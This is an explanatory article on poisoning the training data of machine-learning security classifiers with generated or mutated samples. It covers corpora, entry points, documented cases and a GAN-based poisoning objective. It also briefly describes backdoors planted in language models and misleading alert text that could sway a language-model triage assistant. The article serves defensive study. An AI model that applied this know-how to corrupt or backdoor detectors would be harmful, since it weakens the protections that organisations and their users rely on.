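# Poisoning the training data of security classifiers with generated samples

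## What is a security-training corpus, and what counts as poisoning it?

Much security software now relies on machine learning. Malware detectors estimate whether a program file is harmful, and intrusion detectors and phishing filters do the same for network traffic and email. Language models have begun to sort the alerts that these tools produce. Each of these models learns from labelled examples, such as files marked malicious or benign. The model's security-training corpus is the collection of these examples, which may be files, network records, messages, alerts or reports. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering data in that corpus so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants.

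*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a program that wrote signatures for network worms, and an attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Security tools were likely early targets because a malware corpus is full of files that adversaries wrote, whereas most of the people whose photographs end up in an image corpus have no stake in the resulting classifier.

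Some of those files may be generated samples, meaning that a program produced them. The program can be a generative model, such as a language model or a generative adversarial network (GAN, two neural networks trained against each other until one convincingly imitates real data). It can also be a mutation tool, which alters an existing file while trying to keep it working.

### How one file reaches a detector

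*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a corpus of 3.2 million files, provides a well-documented public example of how a file becomes training data. This section follows an invented 32-bit Windows program through that process.

In March 2024 somebody uploads the program to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products and shares their verdicts. Joyce and colleagues fetch the report within 24 hours. They fetch it again at least 90 days later, because antivirus companies keep updating what their products detect. If a file still looks benign, they make sure it was rescanned at least 30 days after the upload.

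The later verdicts determine the label. A program counts as benign if no product flags it, and as malicious if five or more products with no known relationship flag it. Products that license the same engine, for example, don't give independent verdicts. Joyce and colleagues discard everything in between. No analyst examines the program. Anderson and Roth (2018) explain in *EMBER*, the predecessor of this corpus, that judging a single binary can take even a trained person a long time, and that antivirus scanners already codify much of that expertise.

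Not every labeled program enters the corpus. For each of 64 weeks, the corpus includes 15,000 malicious and 15,000 benign files of the program's type, drawn at random, excluding near-duplicates of files already chosen that week. The person who uploaded the program therefore controlled its contents, but had only indirect influence on its label and on whether it was included.

Next, software converts the program into 2,568 numbers without running it. They include the file's size, the frequency of each byte value, counts of telling text strings, fields from the file's headers, the system functions it calls and details of its digital signature. Names aren't numbers, so a hash function assigns each one to one of a fixed number of slots. The learning algorithm receives only this row of numbers and the label, so it treats two programs with similar rows as similar even if their purposes are very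 different.

The detector consists of 500 small gradient-boosted decision trees, built in sequence, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones leave. Each tree uses thresholds on the features to sort files into as many as 64 groups, called leaves, and each leaf raises or lowers the malware score of the files in it. Joyce and colleagues require at least 100 training files per leaf, so the program's label is one of a hundred or more in any leaf it falls into, and one of 2,626,000 in the whole training set. A single wrong label will rarely change a verdict, but a cluster of them can if the files land in the same leaves as the file the attacker cares about, and those leaves may hold a tiny part of the corpus.

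The finished detector caught 94.48% of the malware in a test set of 606,000 files from the twelve weeks after the training period, while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign files. Testing on later files matters because of concept drift, the change over time in the data a model receives. Drift forces vendors to retrain regularly, and each retraining is another chance for an outsider's files to enter the training data.

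Joyce and colleagues note that large security companies collect files from their customers' machines and exchange them under private agreements. A commercial corpus can therefore differ from the research corpus described above in its files and its labels.

### The public corpora

Poisoning experiments often use four public corpora. EMBER, from 2018, covers 1.1 million Windows files and labels a file benign if no vendor on VirusTotal detected it and malicious if more than 40 did. EMBER2024 uses the zero-and-five rule described above and adds Android, Linux and PDF files. Harang and Rudd (2020) built SOREL-20M from the data of the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs. It holds nearly 20 million files, with labels "derived from multiple sources" and a record of vendor detections. BODMAS is a smaller corpus of Windows files, with dates and malware family names.

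EMBER can mean a dataset, a feature format or a classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) points this out, then uses the name for the classifier. The dataset has two early editions. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) describes the second, which has 600,000 labelled and 200,000 unlabelled training files.

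Requiring more than 40 detections rather than five makes a wrong "malicious" label improbable, but it also excludes the disputed files, which a real product must judge too. Anderson and Roth themselves call EMBER a relatively "easy" dataset. Detection scores on it probably overstate how well a detector works, and a poisoning result on it may not hold for messier data.

### Evasion, mistakes and accidents

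Evasion is the attack that people most often confuse with poisoning. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, write the trained detector as a function f, with f(x) = 1 for a file x that it judges malicious and f(x) = 0 for one it judges benign. In evasion f stays as it is. The attacker looks for a change δ to the file such that f(x) = 1 but f(x + δ) = 0. In poisoning the attacker turns the training set D into D′, so that training produces a different detector f′, with f′(x) ≠ f(x) for some x. The malware itself can then arrive unaltered. (A backdoor is the exception: the attacker must also put a trigger, a particular feature pattern, into the file that is to slip through.)

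Taken literally, the second formula is too broad. Any retraining on new data changes some verdicts, and nobody would call that an attack. The definition must also require that someone shaped D′ in order to get f′. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues likewise excludes flaws that involve no adversary.

Honest labelling mistakes are not poisoning, and EMBER2024 shows how common they could be. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. If they had labelled files on the day of upload, their rule would have marked all 6,315 as benign. The people who wrote this malware were presumably trying to get past antivirus products, not to corrupt a training set. Yet each file would have added a row with malicious features and a benign label, which is what a poisoner tries to plant. Nobody can tell from the data alone whether such a row is a mistake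 or an attack. This hardly matters to a defender who only wants to remove bad labels, but anyone who wants to claim an attack needs evidence from outside the corpus, such as who uploaded which files and when.

Whether a sample is generated does not determine whether it is poison. Synthetic data can contaminate a corpus by accident. For example, a company might test its product with files from a mutation tool, and an employee might upload them to an aggregation service, through which they end up in other companies' training sets. A team might also fill out a rare class of attack traffic with GAN output that resembles no real traffic. Either mistake could make the model worse without any attacker being involved. In adversarial training, defenders deliberately add altered files with correct labels to harden the model.

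### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

A poisoning attack can aim to damage a classifier generally, make it miss a threat, or make it flag good software. Vassilev and colleagues call the first an availability attack, which makes the model so inaccurate overall that people stop using it. In their example, from early work on spam, the attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block real messages. The other two aims are integrity violations, in which the model still works but gives the answer the attacker wants in selected cases. Targeted poisoning, sometimes called micro-targeted, changes the verdict on one or a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest.

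False alarms get less attention than missed malware. Kozák and Jureček, who study harmless files altered to look malicious, point out that false alarms can block legitimate suppliers' products and reduce trust in the antivirus product. They adopt an older scheme in which an integrity attack causes more missed malware and an availability attack causes more errors of both kinds. Poisoning that makes a single competitor's installer look malicious fits neither category, but it does fit the NIST definition of targeted poisoning.

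The literature also uses "targeted" for attacks where the target is a class rather than a file. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, observe that this sense makes no useful distinction for a detector with two possible verdicts, since each file has only one wrong verdict. They also list a milder goal, lowering the model's confidence without changing its verdict.

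Attackers' knowledge is usually described on a scale from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the training data and the model's design and settings, while a black-box attacker has almost nothing, except perhaps the chance to submit files and read the verdicts. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of grey-box attackers in between. One that fits malware detection well knows which features the detector uses and can gather data similar to its training set, but has never seen the model. Published feature formats and public corpora make that much knowledge easy to get. White-box experiments measure the worst case, and they are weak evidence of what an outsider could do to a commercial product.

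An attacker's control over the training data is separate from what the attacker knows. In Aryal and colleagues' study, the attacker knows nothing about the eight kinds of model under attack and picks files at random, but can reverse the labels of 10% and then 20% of the training data. In a corpus the size of EMBER2024's training set, that would mean relabeling 262,600 and then 525,200 files, which few outsiders could do.

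*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels, the inputs or both. An attacker needs access to the defender's stored labels to change them directly, but may be able to supply inputs just by uploading them, which is one of several methods. In clean-label poisoning, every inserted sample has its correct label, so checking labels will not reveal the attack.

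Vassilev and colleagues define clean-label poisoning a little differently, as poisoning by an attacker who does not control the labels. Their example is malware that attackers submit and antivirus engines label. An uploader does not control the engines' verdicts but can use a technique called label spoofing to make them wrong. A spoofed sample therefore fits their definition but is not clean-label in the strict sense, because its label is incorrect.

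### How to measure the damage

The invented counts below compare three detectors. One was trained on clean data, one on data with 50 poisoned files aimed at a single piece of malware, and one on data with 10,000 files whose labels were reversed. All three are tested on the same 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, including the targeted malware.

| | Clean | Targeted poisoning | Indiscriminate poisoning |
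|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned files among 100,000 training files | 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Malicious test files caught | 4,700 | 4,700 | 4,200 |
| Benign test files wrongly flagged | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| Recall | 94.0% | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| F1 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Verdict on the chosen file | malicious | benign | malicious |

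Accuracy is the share of all test files that the detector classifies correctly. Recall is the share of malicious files it catches, here 4,700 of 5,000. The false positive rate is the share of benign files it wrongly flags. F1 combines misses (malicious files not caught) and false alarms (benign files flagged) in one figure. It equals twice the number of malicious files caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms.

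The indiscriminate attack changes every one of these figures, but the targeted attack changes none of them. After retraining, the second detector misses the chosen file but happens to catch another that the clean detector missed, so their totals are identical. Without that coincidence, accuracy would have fallen from 96.50% to 96.49%, a drop nobody would investigate. A real defender probably wouldn't have the chosen file in the test set, but the detector would still pass that file every time it appeared, on any number of computers.

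The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the poisoned model misjudges as intended. With one chosen file, the rate can only be 0% or 100%, so an experiment needs many targets or many repeated trainings before the figure means much. It also needs a clean model for comparison, because a file that the clean model also misses doesn't count as a successful attack.

The poisoning ratio is the number of poisoned samples as a share of all training samples. In the table, it is 0.05% for the targeted attack and 10% for the indiscriminate one. The ratio can be given per target or in total. Twenty targets with 50 poisoned files each would be 0.05% per target but 1% in total. Even a small ratio can mean many files. In a training set the size of EMBER2024's, 0.05% is about 1,300 files, and each would have to survive the labelling rule, the duplicate filter and the random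 draw.

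## Where can generated samples enter the training process?

An attacker could insert generated samples at ten stages, from the public upload of a file to training shared by several organisations. The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. Exposure at a stage is "observed" if somebody recorded it in a working service, "demonstrated" if researchers produced it in an experiment, and "argued" if it only follows from how the stage works. Even observed exposure doesn't mean the model was damaged, because samples can reach a training set without making the resulting model worse.

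### Public submission and threat feeds

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal. Privileged users and subscribers to its data feed can then retrieve the file and its report, as *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Those who build datasets may train on both.

Security companies use such feeds because they need more files than they can collect themselves. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) put the need at tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular products, and code that different compilers turn into different files. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, a talk at the 2019 CAMLIS conference, names VirusTotal and ReversingLabs as feeds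 that antivirus vendors often rely on.

Companies may combine a feed with a small set of files they have vetted, but Severi and colleagues describe screening the feed itself as onerous because it takes specialised staff and tools. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. At ten minutes a file, checking those by hand would take more than 11,000 analysts working eight-hour days. An attacker at this stage therefore needs suitable files and a way to upload them, but no access to the company that will train on them.

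### The VirusTotal mutation case

In the best-known real case, McAfee's Advanced Threat Research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, a group of related programs that lock victims' data and demand payment. Somebody had submitted many samples of the family to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time (when a program was supposedly built) and equivalent text strings, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar.

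The team found that someone had made the variants by running an original file through a mutation tool, without using a generative model. Many of the variants could not run, yet several vendors assigned them to the ransomware family.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, keeps this case in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An early version appears in keithmanville's *added VirusTotal case-study* (2020), a change made to the catalogue's files in December 2020. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the description and classes the case as "Ingest Poisoning". PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, classes it as an incident and dates it to 1 January 2020, which may only be a placeholder for the year. These entries all trace back to the McAfee team, so they count as a single report. They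 are also vague about how many variants were broken. According to the 2020 summary, the variants "wouldn't always be executable", but according to the list of steps beneath it, most of them failed to run.

The entries don't establish why the person did it. A criminal trying to confuse detectors, a researcher, or a student trying out the tool could all have left the same traces. The case's title calls this "poisoning", which is unproven without evidence of intent.

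The effect on classifiers is also unproven. According to keithmanville, the variants "poisoned the dataset" from which models learn to recognise the family, but the entry doesn't identify a model or include recall or false positive rates from before and after. To measure the damage, someone would have to train the same classifier with and without the variants. The labels are debatable too, because a file that cannot run is not working ransomware, even if its code comes from the family. The case does show that mutated samples reached a working aggregation service in bulk and that several vendors gave them the family's name.

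### Labels, duplicates and features

Severi and colleagues designed a clean-label attack because they considered it impossible for an attacker to control the verdicts of several independent antivirus engines. Later experiments weaken that assumption. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues introduced label spoofing, and Yang and colleagues altered harmless programs so that they crossed common thresholds for a "malicious" label on VirusTotal. The documented checks are agreement among engines and a later rescan, both used in EMBER2024.

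Removing near-duplicates makes bulk submission less effective. Dolejš and colleagues compare files by a similarity hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when the file changes little, and drop files whose fingerprints are too close. Such a filter would probably catch many variants with 98% similar code and might miss those with 74%, though code similarity and hash similarity aren't interchangeable. The attacker needs files that differ enough to survive the filter but produce features similar enough to reinforce one another in training. Dolejš and colleagues describe removing duplicates from their clean data but not from their poisoned files, so their experiment doesn't show how many poisoned files would survive.

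No new samples enter during feature extraction, but this step can miss defects that would reveal that a sample was generated. The extractor doesn't run the files, so it produces a full row of numbers for a broken variant just as it does for a working one. Running each file in a virtual machine would expose many broken variants, but it would take much more computing time per file.

The extractor can also discard information that is useful for screening. Dolejš and colleagues set timestamps and checksums to zero so that the model cannot learn from quirks of how they gathered the files. That is sensible for training, but a shared compile time helped to identify the VirusTotal variants. A defender can leave such fields out of the features but keep them for screening.

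### Synthetic data that the defender adds

Defenders sometimes add generated samples to a corpus themselves, for instance variants of a rare malware family. Only their own staff and suppliers can write to the corpus at this stage, but an outsider can influence the originals used to generate the new samples. If one original is mislabeled and a mutation tool makes 50 variants that inherit its label, the corpus will contain 51 mislabeled samples. A GAN trained on a poisoned class could also imitate the poisoned samples along with the real ones.

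Ordinary checks may not apply to these additions. Variants made in-house usually take the label of their original, so no antivirus engine checks that label independently, and a team that generates them after removing duplicates will not filter them for duplicates. It is unclear how often security vendors work this way. The risk is inferred from how the process works rather than from a recorded attack.

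### First training and downloaded datasets

A team may also download a finished dataset for the first training run. Its builders decided what to include, but outsiders may still control part of what the team receives. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how this could happen with large image collections.

Many such collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing billions of images would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images from the listed addresses, sometimes years after the list was published. If the owner of a domain name stops paying to renew it, anyone can take over the name and serve a different image from the old address, which the list still pairs with the original caption.

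Carlini and colleagues estimated that 60 dollars could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. In LAION-400M, that share is about 41,000 images. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than 1,000 dollars in total, because collecting the images had taken nearly a year.

To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten collections and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They returned an error for every image request, so nobody received altered images. In a separate local test, they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60% of the time.

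The researchers also studied Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a known schedule. A malicious edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in that copy, even if editors reverse it minutes later. Without making any edits, the researchers conservatively estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in one copy this way, although Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably have prevented an attack that large.

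After being warned, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that change completely if any part of an image changes. A downloader can then reject an image that differs from the original. This check also rejects usable images, because websites resize and re-encode images for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no such hashes.

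This substitution would be harder in a malware corpus because malware researchers commonly identify files by cryptographic hash. A phishing corpus that lists web addresses without saving the pages would have the same weakness as the image collections, and phishing domains tend to be short-lived.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to attack two of the datasets and found none. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) nevertheless lists "Wikipedia and LAION Attacks (2023)" as one of four prominent real-world cases. The others are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, a Russian-linked network of propaganda sites and a study of warfarin dosing. None involves a security-training corpus. That is only weak evidence that such corpora are clean, because a vendor that found poison in its own feed would have little reason to announce it.

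### Scheduled retraining and automatic labels

Dolejš and colleagues simulated scheduled retraining in a small laboratory experiment with 12,500 Windows files. The defender trains a detector, receives a feed of new files and trains again. The attacker has grey-box knowledge and tests altered malware against a stand-in model trained on public data.

In the main experiment, the altered malware entered the training set labeled as benign. The alterations added material from harmless programs and were meant to leave the malware working. The lightest alterations did the most harm, reducing recall from 94.7% to 86.0% at a total poisoning ratio of 2.85%. Heavier alterations, at ratios between 5.2% and 6.7%, left recall at 93.0% or more. Performance remained stable when the poisoned files had correct labels, so the wrong labels caused the damage.

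The false positive rate also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the threshold above which the detector calls a file malicious rose from 0.60 to 0.79. The detector's ability to rank malicious files above benign ones, measured across all thresholds, hardly changed. Recall probably fell because the defender sets the threshold so that very few files labelled benign score above it. High-scoring malware labelled benign would push that threshold up, and the detector would then miss ordinary malware that scores below it. If so, a defender could recover much of the lost recall by resetting the threshold on trusted files. The experiment covers a single retraining and does not measure effects that build up over several.

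Generated samples can also enter when a vendor uses an existing model to label new files. A malicious file that fools this model gets a benign label and enters the next training set, so an attacker who can evade the labeling model can also poison the training data. In laboratory tests, the heaviest alterations caused the attacker's own stand-in model to classify 50.8% of the malicious files as benign, while attacks tuned to a different kind of detector achieved 0.3%.

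Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter for this stage that admits a file to the corpus only if three models, trained on separate data and using different features, agree. The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The lightly altered files did more harm, and the researchers describe these as highly detectable too. At 560,000 files a day, holding back 15.5% would leave about 87,000 for analysts to review.

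The researchers did not test the whole process together. They assumed wrong labels to measure the damage and tested the filter separately. They showed that mislabelled files harm a retrained detector, but not that a labelling model would let enough of them through to cause that harm.

### Feedback from users and analysts

Email filters learn from user reports, including those submitted by spammers. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Bursztein of Google reports that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw at least four large attempts. The attackers needed many accounts and messages to report, but no access to Google's stored training data.

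This evidence is stronger than the VirusTotal case in one respect, because the company running the product saw the attempts and identified their purpose. Bursztein doesn't say how much spam got through as a result. He recommends limiting how much any user or group of internet addresses can contribute, comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and not releasing a classifier that fails on a trusted set of examples.

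Spammers can also influence a filter by sending mail for it to learn from. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. They also showed a narrower attack that stopped a victim from receiving particular messages. Both attacks relied on the content of the messages, unlike the attacks on Gmail, which manipulated the labels.

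Feedback from security analysts is harder for outsiders to manipulate. An analyst who closes an alert as harmless may create a training label, but analysts are few and work under named accounts. An outsider would need a stolen account, an insider's help, or activity that reliably misleads the analyst. If a language model drafts the verdict, misleading text in an alert or report might be enough. The Gmail attempts show that attackers target public feedback, but they provide little evidence of how often analysts' feedback is wrong.

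### Fine-tuning sets and downloaded models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller collection for a particular job. A hundred planted reports make up 1% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000, while 100 planted files are under 0.004% of EMBER2024's training set. A small set is easier to read through, however. The team that assembles the set controls what goes in, but generated samples can still enter if the team copies reports from public sites or reuses a collection that somebody else labelled.

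The starting model may already contain a backdoor. Severi and colleagues doubted that this route suited attacks on malware detectors, because security companies prefer to train models themselves or to rent hardware and control the software. Their argument was reasonable for decision trees and small networks, but it is less convincing for large language models, which few security teams can afford to train from scratch.

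A team that downloads a language model usually receives the parameters but not the training text, so it cannot check that text for poisoned samples. According to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic found that 250 tampered documents could create a backdoor, and that larger models needed no more of them than smaller ones. A model trained on a huge corpus can therefore be backdoored even if only a tiny share of the documents are poisoned.

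An attacker can also replace a stored model. Trend Micro found 1,453 AI models with exploitable vulnerabilities in the registries it examined. Replacing a model changes its behaviour without changing any training data, so it is not data poisoning, though the buyer of a security product may see the same symptoms. Joint guidance by NSA (2025) and other government agencies treats the data supply chain, deliberately modified data and drift as separate risk areas.

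### Training shared among organisations

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A coordinator sends each member the current model. Each member trains it on its own data and returns the changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator then averages these changes and begins another round. Banks could build a shared fraud or intrusion detector this way.

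In collaborative learning, every member can influence the shared model. An attacker might join the group, break into a member's systems, or plant samples in a public feed that a member already uses. The last option is ordinary data poisoning that reaches the shared model through the member. A member that controls its own training can also alter the model updates it sends back. This is called model poisoning because the training data need not contain anything wrong. Hershkovitz treats data poisoning and model poisoning as separate types and lists collaborative learning among the entry points for attackers.

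Averaging the members' changes dilutes poison from any one member. Suppose 20 members hold 100,000 files each, and one member's set contains 1,000 poisoned files. The poisoning ratio is 1% for that member but 0.05% across all members. A dishonest member can offset the dilution by exaggerating its changes, so a coordinator may cap the size of each change or use a median instead of an average, because a few extreme values barely affect a median.

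Federated learning keeps members' files private from the coordinator, so it cannot compare labels or search for near-duplicates across members, as it could with a central corpus. If all 20 members take files from the same public feed, each may keep one copy of the same poisoned sample and find nothing unusual. Limiting the size of each member's changes to the model wouldn't catch this, since every member is honest and their changes agree. This risk is inferred from the design of federated training. A vendor could reduce it by having members exchange hashes of their files.

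### The stages compared

This table lists checks that researchers or companies have described or that follow from the usual process. Commercial vendors may run others.

| Stage | Who can write to it | What is normally checked | What an attacker needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public submission and threat feeds | Anyone who can upload a file | Antivirus scans; little manual screening | Suitable files and a way to upload them | Observed on VirusTotal; effect on models unknown |
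| Labelling | Antivirus engines and dataset builders | Agreement among engines; later rescans | Files that engines misjudge, or poison that works with correct labels | Wrong labels demonstrated on VirusTotal |
| De-duplication and feature extraction | The defender; outsiders only through their files | Similarity between files; seldom whether a file runs | Files different enough to survive but similar in their features | Argued; broken variants did receive family labels |
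| Synthetic data | The defender's staff and suppliers | Often no independent label | Influence over the originals | Argued |
| First training | The training team; owners of web pages that a dataset lists | Hashes, where the dataset has them | Control of listed pages, or files in a downloaded corpus | Demonstrated for image datasets; no use in the wild found |
| Scheduled retraining | Anyone who can reach the feed | Filters on new files; tests of the new model | Mislabelled files arriving before a retraining | Demonstrated in a laboratory for one retraining |
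| Automatic labelling | The existing model; outsiders through their files | Agreement among several models | Files that the labelling model misjudges | Parts demonstrated in a laboratory; whole loop argued |
| User and analyst feedback | Users; authorised analysts | Limits per user; comparison with the old model | Many accounts, or a way to mislead or impersonate an analyst | Observed for Gmail users; argued for analysts |
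| Fine-tuning sets and downloaded models | The team, its data suppliers and the model's makers | Review of the small set; the original training text is often unavailable | Planted documents, or control of a published model | Backdoors demonstrated in language models; argued for security products |
| Federated learning | Every member; outsiders through members' data | Size and agreement of members' changes, not their files | Membership, a compromised member or a shared feed | Argued from the design |

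## What do generative models add to a poisoning attack?

An attacker who can plant only a limited number of samples wants each one to do as much damage as possible. To choose them well, the attacker has to predict how the model will change when it learns from them. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

max over P of Err(S, w\*), where w\* = argmin over w of L(T ∪ P, w)

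The expression after "where" describes the defender's training. T is the genuine training data, P is the poison, and w is the model's parameters. The loss L measures how badly the model fits T and P combined, and w\* is the value of w that minimizes L. Err(S, w\*) is the trained model's error on S, a set of clean samples. The attacker controls only P and looks for the P that maximizes this error. In targeted poisoning, S can be a single file.

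### Why the exact solution is costly

Altering a poisoned sample slightly changes w\*, and the attacker must know how w\* changes to judge whether the alteration helped. For simple models, the attacker can calculate this because training has a single best solution that satisfies known equations, and those equations also show how the solution changes when a sample changes. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes such an attack on a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest possible margin between two classes. One crafted sample raised the classifier's error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%.

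No such shortcut exists for deep networks. They learn in thousands of small steps, and the attacker has to trace a sample's influence through all of them. For a network with 10 million parameters that trains for 10,000 steps, saving every intermediate version at four bytes per parameter takes 400 gigabytes, and the attacker needs a new record each time the poison changes. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this memory requirement led attackers to craft poisoned samples one at a time. A method from 2017 needs less memory because it retraces the training backwards. According to Ramirez and colleagues, it worked against spam filters and malware detectors as well as digit classifiers, but it also produces only one sample at a time.

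An attacker doesn't always need the exact solution. *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) reports that a rule of thumb can efficiently corrupt linear classifiers, which separate classes with a straight boundary. A generator may therefore take far less computation than the exact solution but still more than a simple attack that works well enough.

### A generator with two opponents

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, avoid solving the two-level problem directly. They train a neural network, the generator G, to produce poisoned samples from random noise. As in an ordinary GAN, a discriminator D tries to tell these samples from genuine ones. They add a classifier C, which stands in for the model under attack and learns from a mixture of genuine and poisoned data. The combined objective is:

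min over G, max over D and C, of α·V(D, G) + (1 − α)·W(C, G)

V and W have these definitions:

V(D, G) = mean of log D(x) + mean of log(1 − D(G(z)))

W(C, G) = −[λ · mean of L(G(z)) + (1 − λ) · mean of L(x)]

Here x is a genuine sample, z is random noise and G(z) is a poisoned sample. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is genuine. L is now the classifier's loss on one sample, and λ is the share of poison in its training mixture.

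V is high when the discriminator separates genuine from poisoned samples well. W is high when the classifier fits its training mixture well. The discriminator and the classifier are each trained to raise their own term, while the generator is trained to lower both. The generator therefore has to produce samples that pass as genuine but that the classifier still misclassifies.

The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances resemblance to real data against damage to the classifier. The generator is trained only to imitate real data at α = 1, as in an ordinary GAN, and only to cause damage at α = 0.

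Training the three networks in alternation, a few small steps each, saves computation because it avoids fully training a classifier for every candidate sample. Once trained, the generator can produce any number of samples quickly. However, it can raise the classifier's loss only on its own poisoned samples, whereas the two-level problem concerns errors on clean samples. Researchers therefore have to check afterwards whether errors on clean samples increased.

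Muñoz-González and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a toy example in which a simple classifier separates two slightly overlapping clouds of points. As α falls from 1, the poison moves from the middle of the cloud it imitates towards the overlap. At α = 0 it ends up far from any real data. The researchers trained a classifier on 40 genuine points and eight poisoned ones. The attack was very effective at α = 0 but had little effect when the poison had to resemble real points.

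### What the generator achieved on images

The main experiments use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. In the basic test, a classifier learned to tell 3s from 5s using 1,000 images. The attacker replaced real 5s with generated images labelled "5". Before training, the defender removed outliers with a filter built from trusted images.

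At α = 0.1 and a total poisoning ratio of 40%, the error rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. That ratio is very high, because with two classes of equal size, poison makes up 80% of all images labelled "5". Larger values of α did less damage. The attack also did less damage to a classifier that separates sneakers from ankle boots, although its error without poison was higher, at 4.75%. With the ratio fixed at 20%, the effect shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

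A narrower attack needed much less poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 images of all ten digits and tried to make it classify 3s as 5s. At a poisoning ratio of 4%, or 400 images, it misclassified 13.1% of the 3s as 5s, up from 1.1%, while its overall error rose only slightly. The attack still targeted a whole class, and they didn't test whether it could change the verdict on one chosen file.

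The attacker in these tests knows the training data, the features and the model, and controls the labels of the poison. All the evidence comes from images, where any combination of pixel values is still an image. A generator of malware features could easily produce a combination that no real program could have, such as a file size that contradicts the file's contents.

### Three kinds of generator

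GANs and diffusion models imitate real data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, then turns pure noise into a new sample step by step. Language models produce text, such as emails or fake threat reports that could mislead a security assistant.

Some mutation tools choose their alterations at random or through genetic search, which keeps and recombines the sets of changes that work best. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a reward when its changes get a file past a detector. The program learns which changes evade detection, not how to produce malware from nothing. Mutation tools are therefore not generative models in the strict sense, but most malware studies use them. One likely reason is that altering a real program at least starts with something that runs.

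*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes two sets of 44,347 and 33,596 altered malware files from five tools, only one of which contains a GAN. In that tool, Pesidious, the GAN produces harmless-looking file parts, such as lists of imported functions, and reinforcement learning decides which changes to make. Pesidious produced 47.5% of the files in the larger set and 24.1% in the smaller one. Because the label "AI-generated malware" can cover files from different kinds of programs, it helps to check which kind a poisoning study used.

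Both supporters of generative models and people who warn about them claim that the models let a poisoner produce more samples, and more varied and realistic ones, with less skill or money. Testing each claim requires a comparison with a simpler method, such as flipping the labels of real samples or altering files at random.

### Volume

Ramirez and colleagues describe an autoencoder, another kind of neural network, that produced poisoned samples up to 239 times faster than a method that computes each sample from the target model's gradients. That gradient-based method requires a lot of computation, however. Reversing the labels of existing samples takes almost no computing time, so a generator can hardly be faster than that.

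Mutation tools can already produce large numbers of samples without a generative model, as the VirusTotal ransomware variants showed. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* produced its tens of thousands of files on a single shared server, with tools that didn't use the server's graphics processors.

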